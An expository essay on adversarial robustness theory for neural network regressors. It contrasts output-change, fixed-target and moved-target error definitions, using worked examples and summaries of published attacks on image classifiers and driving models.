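# Why adversarial examples are ill-defined for neural network regressors

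## Classifiers, regressors and small changes of input

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine learning model gives a wrong answer. In the standard case, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a neural network (a function whose many adjustable numbers are set by training on examples) that had recognised the object now names a different one. Research grew quickly after 2013 and has dealt mostly with models that pick a label from a fixed list. Other models output a number, such as a price, a position or a dose. An attacker can alter their inputs in the same way, but it is much less clear what would count as success.

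Classifiers output discrete labels and regressors output continuous numbers, a distinction the US standards institute NIST (2025) also makes. Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, attacked a network that does both. It reads CT scans of a plastic test block, and some of the scans show a faint cylinder, 3 to 7 millimetres across, inside the plastic. For each scan, the network outputs a confidence score from 0 (no cylinder) to 3 (certainly a cylinder) and the coordinates of the cylinder's centre. The score is a classification because it has only four possible values, and two scans either get the same value or they don't. The coordinates are a regression because they can vary continuously, so two scans almost never get exactly the same ones.

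The distinction between classifiers and regressors depends partly on how the output is processed. The network computes the score as a continuous number between 0 and 1, which the designers then divide into four ranges. A small change in that number affects the final score only if it crosses a boundary between ranges. The coordinates are not divided into ranges, so any change in them appears in the output.

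### The right answer, the model and the training data

Write f*(x) for the correct answer to an input x. This true function f* covers every possible input, including inputs that nobody has ever collected. The model f is an attempt to imitate it, on the evidence of training data: pairs of an input x and a target y. The targets are usually imperfect readings of f*. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, use the standard statistical form,

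y = f*(x) + noise,

where f*(x) is the expected target for the input x and the noise averages out to zero. In the CT case human observers supplied the targets by pointing at the centre of the cylinder. Two people looking at the same faint smudge will point at slightly different spots. A training target is one such click, while f*(x) is more like the average of a great many.

Anyone who has the model can compute f at any input, but f* is known only at the training inputs, and only with noise. An attacker's altered image is normally not one of those inputs. For classifiers, the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), by Petersen and Zech, points out that the true classifier has to cover a photograph with noise added, even though it is not a regular photograph, because a person can still say what it shows.

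### Measuring a small change

To a model, an image of n pixels is a list of n numbers. Write x' for the altered image and δ = x' − x for the change. Most work measures the size of δ in one of two ways:

L2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²)

L∞ norm: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

The L2 norm measures the straight-line distance between two images, and the L∞ norm measures the largest change to any single pixel. The two norms can rank changes in opposite orders. In an image of 256 by 256 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, turning a single black pixel white is a change of size 1 in both norms. Shifting all 65,536 pixels by 0.007 is a change of size 0.007 in the L∞ norm and about 1.8 in the L2 norm.

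The attacker may replace the input x with any x' that satisfies ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε, where ε is a fixed limit. These inputs form the perturbation set B(x). The norm does not depend on what the picture shows. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used the L∞ set as a stand-in for images that look alike and left better measures of similarity to future work.

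### The attack on image classifiers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term. They took an image x that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change that would produce it:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l, with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The exact minimum is hard to find, so the researchers approximated it with a numerical optimiser. In one set of altered images, with an average distortion of about 0.0065, the image classifier AlexNet labelled every image "ostrich". Random noise was far less effective. Handwritten digits with so much noise that a person could hardly read them were still classified correctly about half the time, while digits that the researchers had altered on purpose were always misclassified, with roughly a sixteenth of the distortion.

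The researchers counted "ostrich" as a mistake without collecting new labels for the altered pictures. They kept the label of the original, reasoning that a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, supported this with a point about how computers store images. An 8-bit file discards brightness differences below 1/255 of the range, so if the classes are well separated, a classifier should give the same label to two images that differ by less than that. Petersen and Zech include the assumption in their definition, under which x' is an adversarial example for x if it lies within the budget, the true classifier gives both images the same label, and the model classifies x correctly and x' incorrectly.

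The assumption is about content, not visibility. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) notes that the literature had no consistent definition of an adversarial example, and distinguishes changes that a person cannot detect from changes that merely preserve the content. For example, someone streaming a pirated boxing match can visibly crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, and viewers will tolerate it because it is still the same match. The crop leaves the correct label, "boxing match", unchanged, but it changes the correct output for a regressor that predicts the position of a boxer's head in the frame.

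The proximity assumption, as *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) calls it, is that f*(x') and f*(x) almost always agree when x' differs only slightly from x. Under this assumption, the competing definitions of an adversarial example nearly coincide for an accurate classifier, so it matters little which one a researcher picks.

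### Rates of change

Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why tiny changes can have large effects. Their explanation needs the gradient. For a model with a numerical output, the gradient ∇f(x) lists, pixel by pixel, how fast the output rises as that pixel gets brighter. For a small change δ,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · δ,

where the dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε gains most by moving every pixel by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. If the gradient's entries have average size m, the output rises by εmn. That figure grows with the number of pixels n, although no pixel has moved by more than ε. With 65,536 pixels, m = 0.001 and ε = 0.007, the average pixel contributes 0.000007 and all of them together contribute 0.46. The calculation is exact for a linear model, and Goodfellow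 and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for it to work on them as well.

This arithmetic does not involve labels. The attack changes a number, which a classifier converts into a label only at the end, so the same mechanism applies to regressors. However, the mechanism does not establish that a large change in a regressor's output is an error.

The gradient describes the model near one point. The Lipschitz constant caps the rate of change everywhere: it is the smallest K for which

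|f(x') − f(x)| ≤ K ‖x' − x‖ for every pair x, x'.

If K is 2 and the budget is 0.1, the output cannot move by more than 0.2. (For a vector of outputs, a norm replaces the absolute value.) Szegedy and colleagues showed how to bound K for a network by bounding each layer separately and multiplying the results. For AlexNet, the bounds on eight layers ran from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000, which is too loose to settle much. They noted that a small enough bound would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that they exist.

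### FGSM, PGD and adversarial training

A label has no useful gradient, because it stays constant and then jumps. An attacker on a classifier therefore works with the loss, the number that training minimises, which is high when the model gives the right label y a low probability. With θ for the model's adjustable numbers, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues is

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y)).

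This is the attacker's best move from the linear calculation, with the loss in place of the output, and it takes one gradient computation. A budget of 0.007 was enough to change how GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier of the time, classified a photograph of a panda. On handwritten digits, a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller step size α:

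xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, xₜ, y)) )

When a step leaves the perturbation set, the projection Π moves the result back to the nearest point in the set. For the L∞ norm, that means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. This is evidence about a search procedure, which could still miss rare, much worse inputs.

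Adversarial training uses the attack to produce training data. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over x' in B(x) of loss(θ, x', y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack, which PGD approximates. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the worst inputs the attack finds. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% by training on them. By 2017, Mądry and colleagues had trained networks that kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits against their strongest attacks, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

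In the min-max formula the input changes to x' and the target y stays where it was. Goodfellow and colleagues were open about this: in adversarial training, they wrote, a heuristic stands in for the human labeller and "copies labels from nearby points". Current definitions do the same. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, define an adversarial example for a classifier as an input x' = x + δ with

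‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and f(x') ≠ y,

where p names the norm and y is the correct label of the original x. They add in words that the input should look innocuous to a human inspector, but f*(x') appears nowhere in the formula.

### When the answer is a number

Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, had already made explicit the assumption that the label stays the same. They added an "oracle", written f* here, to the definition and required f*(x) = f*(x'). They pointed out that earlier definitions omitted this condition because they relied on an unstated assumption that f* is continuous almost everywhere.

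When the outputs are labels, continuity is enough to ensure that a small enough change of input leaves the right answer unchanged. A function whose only values are "panda" and "wombat" cannot change without a jump, so it is constant near any point where it is continuous, and a small enough budget keeps the attacker inside that constant region. A continuous f* with numerical values, however, can change at every point. Continuity then guarantees only that a small change of input makes a small change in the right answer.

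The conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit is a regression problem with a known true function, f*(x) = 1.8x + 32. If the input rises by half a degree, the correct output rises by 0.9, and so does the output of a perfect regressor. A regressor that was correct at the original input but did not change its output would now be wrong by 0.9. A smaller increase in the input produces a proportionally smaller increase in the correct output, but never zero.

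The same thing happens with the CT network, where nobody can write down f*. Suppose an attacker brightens the cylinder slightly along one edge and dims it along the opposite edge. Any observer would still say that the cylinder is certainly there, so the score of 3 stands. But the spot a careful observer would point to may well shift by a fraction of a pixel. Balli and colleagues require the human reading of both outputs to stay the same, which is a much stricter requirement for the coordinates than for the score. To attack the coordinates, they first sorted the distance between the network's answer and the human one into three bands, which turned the regression back into a classification.

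Another solution is to allow only changes that cannot affect the correct answer. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, study a linear regression problem in which the correct target is one coordinate of the input, up to scale. Their attacker must leave that coordinate unchanged, so the old target is still exactly right for the new input. They could impose this rule because they had built the problem and knew f*, but f* is rarely known in problems that require a neural network.

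A successful attack on a regressor is hard to define without something to play the role of a classifier's label. An attacker can change a classifier's internal numbers as much as the budget allows and still fail if the label stays the same. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) contrasts this with regression, where the attacker simply maximises the change in the output. That maximum is above zero unless the regressor is constant over the whole perturbation set, so by this measure nearly every attack succeeds to some degree. Whether an attack does any harm depends on how large a change is acceptable and which answer the new output should match. Requiring the same label settles both questions for a classifier, but a regressor outputs a number and needs some other criterion.

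## Three definitions of an adversarial example, and why they disagree for continuous outputs

To decide whether an altered input x' has fooled a model, someone has to compare the output f(x') with another value. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use by what that other value is. Some papers take the model's own output at the original input, some take the correct answer at the original input, and some take the correct answer at the altered input. The taxonomy is for classifiers, where comparing means checking whether two labels are the same, but it carries over to any measure of error. For a regressor the obvious measure is the distance between two numbers. The attacker looks for the x' in the perturbation set B(x) that makes this distance largest:

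output change = the largest |f(x') − f(x)|

fixed-target error = the largest |f(x') − f*(x)|

moved-target error = the largest |f(x') − f*(x')|

The literature calls the three definitions prediction change, corrupted instance and error region. Under the corrupted instance definition, x' is a damaged copy of x, and the model should still recover the answer for x. Under the error region definition, the attacker tries to push x into the error region, which is the set of inputs on which the model is wrong.

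Computing the output change requires only the model. Computing the fixed-target error also requires f*(x), and computing the moved-target error requires f* at every input in the perturbation set.

Only the moved-target error guarantees that the model is wrong about the input it actually received. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) made it their default for that reason in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, preferred to measure deviation from "some absolute standard of correct behavior", which also suggests comparing the output with the correct answer for the new input. *SoK* (2024), a survey of what attackers know, likewise uses the true label of the crafted input in its definition.

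A model that equals f* everywhere has zero moved-target error at any budget. Its output change and fixed-target error can still be large, so a researcher who uses either measure may rate a flawless model as fragile.

### When the definitions agree

Diochnos and colleagues name two conditions under which the choice makes no difference:

initial correctness: f(x) = f*(x)

truth proximity: f*(x') = f*(x) for every x' in B(x)

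Truth proximity is a strict form of the proximity assumption from image classification. If both conditions hold, f(x), f*(x) and f*(x') are equal, so it doesn't matter which one a researcher compares with f(x'). Initial correctness alone makes the output change equal the fixed-target error, and truth proximity alone makes the fixed-target error equal the moved-target error.

Their test case shows how much the definitions can disagree even for a classifier. Each input is a list of yes-or-no entries, and a rule answers "yes" only when all the entries it checks are "yes". Suppose the true rule checks 2 entries, while the learned rule checks those 2 and 18 more. To change the learned rule's answer from "no" to "yes", an attacker has to flip every "no" among the 20 entries it checks. About half of them are "no" on a random input, and changing the learned rule's answer takes almost exactly 10 flips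 on average. Making the learned rule wrong never takes more than 3 flips. The attacker sets the 2 entries that the true rule checks to "yes" and makes sure at least one of the other 18 is "no", so the true answer is "yes" but the learned rule answers "no".

The learned rule's output hardly ever changes, even in cases where it should, so the rule looks robust when measured by output change. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, use the term "invariance-based" adversarial examples for inputs whose true label changes while the prediction stays the same.

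### Classifiers near a class boundary

Image classifiers can violate truth proximity too. If x lies just on the cat side of the boundary between cats and dogs, some x' within the budget lies on the dog side. A definition that keeps the old label then demands "cat" for a picture of a dog. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, proposed to repair this with a reference classifier g, which for images is human vision. A change δ within the budget is adversarial for f only if

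f(x) = g(x), g(x + δ) = g(x) and f(x + δ) ≠ g(x).

The middle condition, f(x) = g(x), is the one Wang and colleagues had imposed through their oracle. It excludes ordinary mistakes, in which the model is already wrong at x before any attack.

Suggala and colleagues also worked out when the old definition does no damage. Write η(x) for the most probable label of x. Their margin condition is

Pr( some x' within ε of x has η(x') ≠ η(x) ) = 0.

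The condition means that a randomly drawn input almost never has a differently labelled point within the attack budget. When it holds, a classifier trained on attacked inputs that keep their original labels can still reach the highest possible accuracy. Otherwise, giving the attacks enough weight in the training objective makes the classifier less accurate. They tested this on points drawn from two separate squares, with 30% of the labels flipped at random. The boundary between the classes was at a distance of 1 from each square. For budgets up to 1, the trained classifiers had an error rate of 30%, the lowest possible with such labels. For larger budgets, the error rate could rise above 30%.

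It is less clear whether real image datasets satisfy the margin condition. Suggala and colleagues cite user studies suggesting that CIFAR-10 violates it for L∞ budgets of about 0.1, which is larger than researchers typically use, but they don't settle whether it holds for the usual budgets. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, are more pessimistic. They consider inputs whose label is uncertain, such as a photograph from behind of an animal that could be a cat or a dog. Inputs just outside this uncertain region have a certain label, but a permitted perturbation can turn them into uncertain ones, so no classifier can be robustly correct on any of them. From this they estimate that no classifier could be provably correct throughout the perturbation set for more than 67.49% of CIFAR-10 images. The best method in 2023 reached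 62.84%.

If that estimate is roughly right, the disagreement near the boundaries could affect a good part of the data, because a layer that is thin in distance can still contain many images when each image consists of 3,072 numbers. But the estimate depends on a probability density fitted over those 3,072 dimensions, which is hard to get right. Whether or not the estimate is accurate, a small enough budget restores truth proximity exactly away from the boundaries, so the definitions agree there.

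### The argument for regressors

A regression problem has no class boundaries for the trouble to stay near. The argument runs as follows.

1. An attack succeeds when the model's output for x' is wrong for x'.
2. The output change and the fixed-target error compare f(x') with a value that belongs to x. They measure the error at x' reliably only if f*(x') = f*(x).
3. If f* is not constant around x, then every perturbation set around x contains some x' with f*(x') ≠ f*(x), however small the budget.
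4. In most regression problems f* is not constant around most inputs.
5. So at most inputs, the output change and the fixed-target error can report a failure where the model is right, and can miss one where it is wrong.

In the margin condition of Suggala and colleagues, the probability that an input has a differently labelled point within the perturbation budget is zero when the classes are well separated. If a continuous f* that is nowhere locally constant replaces η, the probability that an input has a point with a different value within the budget is one, for every budget above zero.

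How far the correct answer can move is the target movement:

target movement = the largest |f*(x') − f*(x)| over B(x)

For a smooth f* and a small L2 budget ε, the most f* can change is roughly ε times the length of its gradient at x. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, say that a model should ideally not be penalised as long as its output moves no further than f* does. Yet their attack maximises the error against the old target, which assumes that the true response has not meaningfully changed. They acknowledge in a footnote that this assumption is "not absolutely true", and that they make it for simplicity because they do not know f*.

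Two of the premises can be challenged. In some applications, depending on what the attacker has altered, x' is better seen as a damaged copy of x, and the right answer is still f*(x), contrary to the first premise. The claim that f* is rarely constant also has exceptions. A price with a legal cap is constant once it reaches the cap, and a risk score may ignore some of its inputs. Even where f* has a slope, an attacker can usually move in some directions without changing the target. Some of the workarounds rely on these consistent perturbations, but they form a surface inside the perturbation set, and a perturbation chosen at random will miss it.

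Initial correctness also fails, and more completely, because a regressor with continuous outputs is exactly right on almost none of its inputs, whereas a classifier is exactly right on most. If "different" means "not equal", as in the classifier definitions, then almost every unperturbed input already counts as a successful attack on almost every regressor. The reference-classifier definition has the opposite problem. It counts an attack only if f(x) = g(x), so a regressor that is slightly wrong everywhere has no adversarial examples. A regression definition therefore has to measure how large a difference is.

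### How far apart the definitions can be

The disagreement has limits, and they follow from the triangle inequality: going from one number to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. For any x' in the perturbation set,

|f(x') − f*(x)| ≤ |f(x') − f*(x')| + |f*(x') − f*(x)|.

The first term on the right is at most the moved-target error and the second is at most the target movement. This holds for every x', including the one that makes the left side largest, so the fixed-target error is at most the moved-target error plus the target movement. Starting from |f(x') − f*(x')| instead gives the same result with the two errors exchanged. Together:

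|fixed-target error − moved-target error| ≤ target movement

The same steps with f(x) and f*(x) in place of f*(x) and f*(x') give

|output change − fixed-target error| ≤ |f(x) − f*(x)|.

The right-hand side is the ordinary error at the original input. It is small for a good model, and anyone with test data can estimate it. Replacing the fixed-target error with the output change therefore makes little difference if the model is accurate. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* makes this replacement. Its example is a network that colours black-and-white photographs, where nobody knows the true colours. Without the target y, the attacker's problem is "ill posed", so the paper assumes y ≈ f(x).

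The target movement, by contrast, depends only on f* and the budget, so improving the model does not reduce it, and test data do not reveal it directly. An engineer can reduce the ordinary error through training without narrowing the gap between the fixed-target and moved-target errors.

Peng and Yang's 2025 paper contains a version of the second bound for averages. If S is the average squared ordinary error plus the average squared output change, then the average squared fixed-target error always lies between S/5 and 2S. A researcher who knows the first two averages therefore knows the third to within a factor of ten. The first two don't involve f*(x'), so they can't be used to tell whether the output moved in the right direction.

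### One function, four models

In this example, the true function of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, is f*(x) = 3x₁. The correct answer at the original input x = (1, 0) is 3, and the attacker may move the input by up to 0.1 in the L2 norm. The correct answer can then range from 2.7 to 3.3, so the target movement is 0.3. All four models in the table output 3 at the original input, so an ordinary test at that point could not distinguish them.

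| Model | Output change | Fixed-target error | Moved-target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 3x₁ (perfect) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| f = 3 (constant) | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| f = 3x₁ + 4x₂ (distracted) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| f = 6 − 3x₁ (reversed) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The output change and the fixed-target error agree in every row because each model is exactly right at x. Both rank the constant model first, because it ignores its input and so no attacker can change its output. The moved-target error ranks the perfect model first and gives the constant model an error of 0.3, because the correct answer changes by that much while the model's output stays the same. The perfect and constant models also show that the bound on the gap is tight in both directions, since for each model the fixed-target and moved-target errors differ by the full target movement.

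The distracted model has learned the correct dependence on x₁ and a false one on x₂. Its gradient, (3, 4), has length 5, so the output can change by up to 0.5. The change is largest at x' = (1.06, 0.08), where the model outputs 3.5. The correct answer there is 3.18, so 0.18 of the change is correct and 0.32 is error. The error is largest at (1, 0.1), where the model outputs 3.4 and the correct answer is still 3, so an attacker who maximises the output change misses this input.

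The reversed model, which lowers its output by as much as the correct answer rises, is the most awkward case for the usual measures. It has the same output change and fixed-target error as the perfect model, but the worst moved-target error in the table. It also meets Nguyen and Raff's ideal of moving no further than f* does, because that ideal compares only the sizes of the two movements, not their directions. The ordinary error at other inputs would reveal the problem, since at (2, 0) the model outputs 0 instead of 6. Nguyen and Raff's training method includes the ordinary error, so it would not produce this model, but a robustness score reported alone lacks this safeguard.

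The constant model's perfect score also depends on the choice of input. Peng and Yang (2024), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, proved that no model can keep the fixed-target error low everywhere. In the example, an attacker can reach (1, 0) from (0.9, 0), where the correct answer is 2.7, and from (1.1, 0), where it is 3.3. The model gives a single output at (1, 0), which must differ from at least one of those answers by at least 0.3. In general, the lowest possible worst-case error is half the largest variation of f* within a perturbation set.

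The perfect model reaches that minimum for this straight-line f*, but generally not for a curved one. The model that reaches the minimum outputs the midpoint between the highest and lowest correct answers in the neighbourhood, which on a curve usually differs from the correct answer at the centre. So the best model by the fixed-target standard can be slightly wrong even without an attack.

### Target, tolerance and missing truth

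The phrase "ill-defined" covers three separate gaps, and filling one of them leaves the others open.

One source of disagreement is the choice of target. *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019), which studies models that turn brain signals into a number, compares the new output with the old true value. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) compares it with the old output. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) notes that regression has no formal definition of an attack and also uses the largest deviation of the output. Peng and Yang describe work on distribution shift as moving the inputs while keeping the relationship between input and target, so the target moves too. They consider both approaches reasonable in different settings. That seems right, but two papers can then use "adversarial error" for different quantities.

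Another gap is the tolerance, the size of error that counts as a failure. The EEG paper counts an attack as successful when the output exceeds the true value by a preset amount t, and the fog paper when the output moves by at least θ. Each paper picks its own threshold. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* defines the adversarial example as the worst point in the set and reports how bad it is. This avoids a threshold but gives every input an adversarial example. A sensible tolerance has to come from how the model is used, since a two-millimetre error may be harmless in locating a shoulder but serious in aiming a radiation beam.

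In the table, the choice of target matters even when the tolerance is well chosen. With a tolerance of 0.25, the perfect model fails and the constant model passes when judged by output change, while moved-target error gives the opposite results. With a tolerance of 0.45, the distracted model fails and the reversed model passes when judged by output change, and moved-target error again gives the opposite results. The two measures disagree about at least one of the four models at every tolerance below 0.6, above which every model passes every test.

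Even if everyone agreed on the moved-target error and on a tolerance of 0.25, an evaluator would still need to know f*(x'), the correct output for an input the attacker has just created. Evaluations of classifiers use the label of x instead, as Zhang and Sun acknowledge. For a regressor, that substitute can be off by as much as the target moves between x and x', which the evaluator doesn't know either.

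### The objection that the error is merely unobservable

A critic can accept all of this and still reject the word "ill-defined", because the moved-target error has an exact formula. It gives a definite number for every model, true function and budget, and it correctly gives the perfect model a zero. Nobody can compute this number, but that is a practical difficulty, and such difficulties are common in statistics. Diochnos and colleagues take this view, separating the definition of risk from the means of computing it. They allow that the other definitions may serve as approximations when the true value at x' is unavailable.

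The objection is mathematically correct. It also resolves the practical problem when f* is a known formula, such as the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, or a simulator that anyone can run on any input, because the evaluator can then compute f*(x').

It has less force where f* is the average of real observations, which exists only for inputs that the world can produce. Peng and Yang's 2025 paper keeps the attacker within that range, so the correct answer always exists. Attackers in experiments often have no such restriction. In one of Nguyen and Raff's data sets, the task is to predict the number of murders in a community from 101 figures, including income per head, the police budget and the share of housing that is occupied. Their attacker may shift all of these figures a little, in whatever combination raises the error most, and the result may describe no possible town. A person can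 still say what an altered picture of a panda shows, but nobody can count the murders in a town that does not exist. For such an x', f*(x') is not just unobservable but undefined until someone chooses how to extrapolate.

Estimating f* leads to a different problem. Suppose an evaluator has a substitute g that is within s of f* throughout the perturbation set. By the triangle inequality, the moved-target error measured against g is within s of the real one. This measurement is informative only if s is well below the errors that the evaluator hopes to find in f. But then g is more accurate than f on the inputs where f has those errors, and it would be odd to deploy f instead. The exception is a g that is too slow or expensive for daily use, such as a panel of experts or a long physical simulation. In that case f is a faster or less expensive approximation of g, and it makes sense to test f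 against g on adversarial inputs.

The moved-target error at an input x is the largest ordinary error anywhere in the perturbation set. It does not compare the model's output at a perturbed point with the output or target at x, so a model with a large error at some nearby point scores badly even if its output hardly changes between x and that point. Goodfellow accepts this because his definition does not require an adversarial example to come from a small change to a clean input. Some people think of robustness as stability, which this error does not measure.

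So the objection refutes the claim that no coherent definition exists, but it does not show that published robustness scores for regressors measure the coherent quantity. Most measure the output change or the fixed-target error, which approximate the moved-target error only up to an unknown change in the target.

### The objection that the movement is negligible

The unknown change in the target may be too small to matter. If f* has Lipschitz constant K, a perturbation of size at most ε changes the target by at most Kε, which goes to zero as ε does. Researchers deliberately choose small ε, so keeping the old target might introduce only a negligible error.

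The three definitions nearly agree when a model is badly unstable. If the distracted model's coefficient on x₂ were 40 instead of 4, its output change, fixed-target error and moved-target error would be about 4.01, 4.01 and 4.00. The model fails under all three definitions, and the choice between them changes the score by less than one percent. The early attacks on neural networks found instabilities of this kind.

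The moved-target error and the output change agree less as the model improves. Suppose a defence reduces the false coefficient from 40 to 4 and then to 0.4. The moved-target error falls from 4.00 to 0.4 to 0.04. The output change falls from 4.01 to 0.5 to 0.303 and can then barely fall further, because 0.3 of it is the correct response to x₁. A developer who watches only the output change sees progress stall, and can get it below 0.3 only by weakening the dependence on x₁, which makes the model worse.

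Shrinking the budget from 0.1 to 0.001 does not make the definitions agree, because every entry in the table becomes a hundred times smaller and their order stays the same. The constant model still beats the perfect one on output change, with 0 against 0.003. With a small budget, the definitions agree only relative to a fixed tolerance much larger than the target movement. Whether the tolerance is that large depends on the application and would have to be checked.

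A budget that looks small may also move the correct output a long way. An L∞ budget lets the attacker shift every input at once, and small changes add up in f* just as they do in a neural network. Suppose the correct price of a house depends on 13 features and rises by $5,000 for each unit of each feature. Shifting all of them up by 0.1 raises the correct price by 13 × 0.1 × $5,000 = $6,500. This effect is easy to miss in image classification, because most pixels have no influence on the correct label when they change slightly. In a table of 13 carefully chosen features, nearly all are included because they influence the correct output.

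Peng and Yang's 2025 paper makes it possible to say more exactly when the movement is negligible. It asks how low the fixed-target error can go for the best possible method, given n training examples, d inputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and an attacker with budget r. For true functions whose rate of change has a limit, the answer, leaving out constant factors, is

n^(−1/(2+d)) + r.

The first term is the ordinary error of learning from limited data. The second comes from the attack, because the correct answers vary within the attacker's reach. When r is below n^(−1/(2+d)), ordinary error dominates and the attack does not change the rate. With one input variable, this critical budget is about 0.1 for 1,000 examples and about 0.01 for a million.

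The objection is reasonable when there is little data or many inputs, because the model's ordinary error is then large enough to hide the movement of the target. With ten inputs and a million examples, the critical budget, at which this movement starts to dominate the error, is still about 0.3. These are worst-case figures that assume only that the function does not change too fast. A neural network on real data may do far better, but its ordinary error would then be smaller, and so would the critical budget.

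## Whether the attacker changes the measurement or the thing measured

Suppose a surveyor's model is perfect and adds £4,000 to the price of a house for every square metre. The owner of a 100-square-metre house worth £400,000 could raise its valuation by building a 20-square-metre extension, or by writing "120" on the form without building anything. The model receives the same input either way and outputs £480,000, which is correct if the extension exists and £80,000 too high if it doesn't.

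The model f, the true function f*, the original input x and the altered input x' are the same in both stories, so no formula containing only these can determine whether the output is an error. The answer also depends on how x' was produced. The form is a record of the house, and f*(x) is the correct price for a house that x describes accurately. If the owner falsifies the record, the house and its correct price f*(x) do not change, so the fixed-target error is the right measure. If the owner changes the house and reports the change truthfully, the correct price becomes f*(x'), so the moved-target error is the right measure.

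This weakens the case for the moved-target error as a default. A large moved-target error guarantees that the model is wrong about the input it received, but the surveyor wants to know about the house, not the form. Research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, often assumes that the attacker falsifies the record. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), the adversary changes only what the agent observes, and what happens next depends on the true state and the agent's action.

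### Real changes that leave the answer alone

Changing the object does not always change the target. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, give the example of a software company that scores job applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, an applicant who contributes more deserves a higher score. If good engineers merely tend to contribute more, the extra work raises the score but not the skill. They call the first case improvement and the second gaming. In both, the applicant has really done the work, so the record of contributions is accurate.

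The moved-target error uses f*(x') as the correct answer, which is wrong in the gaming case. Estimated from data, f*(x') is the average target among inputs that look like x'. This can differ from the target x would have after someone changed it into x'. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) gives a regression example in which the true target equals the first of two features, and the two features are always equal in the original data. A model that outputs 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂ therefore fits the data perfectly. If someone raises only x₂ by 1, the output rises by 0.7 but the target does not change. The original data cannot reveal this because the two features never differ in it.

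So the moved-target error occurs only if the attacker really changes the features and those features causally determine the target. If they are only correlated with it, the old target is still correct, just as it is when the attacker lies about the features. It can be hard to find out which features determine the target. Miller and colleagues proved that designing a scoring rule that rewards improvement is as hard as discovering the causal relations among the variables.

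### Stickers, tilted digits and atoms

A sticker on the lens of a steering camera alters only the image, so the correct steering angle stays the same. A sticker on the road changes the scene itself, but the correct angle still stays the same because it depends on the course of the lane. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) designed their attack on lane-keeping systems in *Dirty Road Can Attack* with this in mind. They printed their patterns on patches of the kind used for road repairs, kept the appearance of the lane lines unchanged, and made everything else on the patch darker than the lines. *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) likewise treats the steering angle without the painted pattern as the correct one. The fixed-target error therefore suits both attacks, even though they change the scene.

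Sato and colleagues describe an earlier attack that is harder to judge. Researchers at Tencent put white stickers on a stretch of road without lane lines, and Tesla's Autopilot followed them as if they were lane lines. Lane lines work by convention, so if the highway authority had put down the same white marks, following them would have been correct. The right steering angle therefore depends on who marked the road, which a camera can't show.

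In steering, the target also changes as the car moves. Once a patch has pulled the car to the right, the correct angle for the next frame includes a correction to the left. An evaluator therefore has to compare each output with the correct angle for the car's position in that frame.

Suppose a regressor predicts how far a handwritten digit is tilted, and its input is a picture of a 7 tilted by 30 degrees. Adding noise to the pixels leaves the correct answer at 30, while turning the digit another 2 degrees changes it to 32. A norm measures only the size of the pixel changes, so a large enough perturbation set contains both changes. But tilting the camera could also produce the second picture. In that case, the correct answer is still 30 if the target is the digit's angle on the page, but 32 if the target is its angle within the picture. The evaluator therefore has to define the target before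 judging whether a perturbation changes the correct answer.

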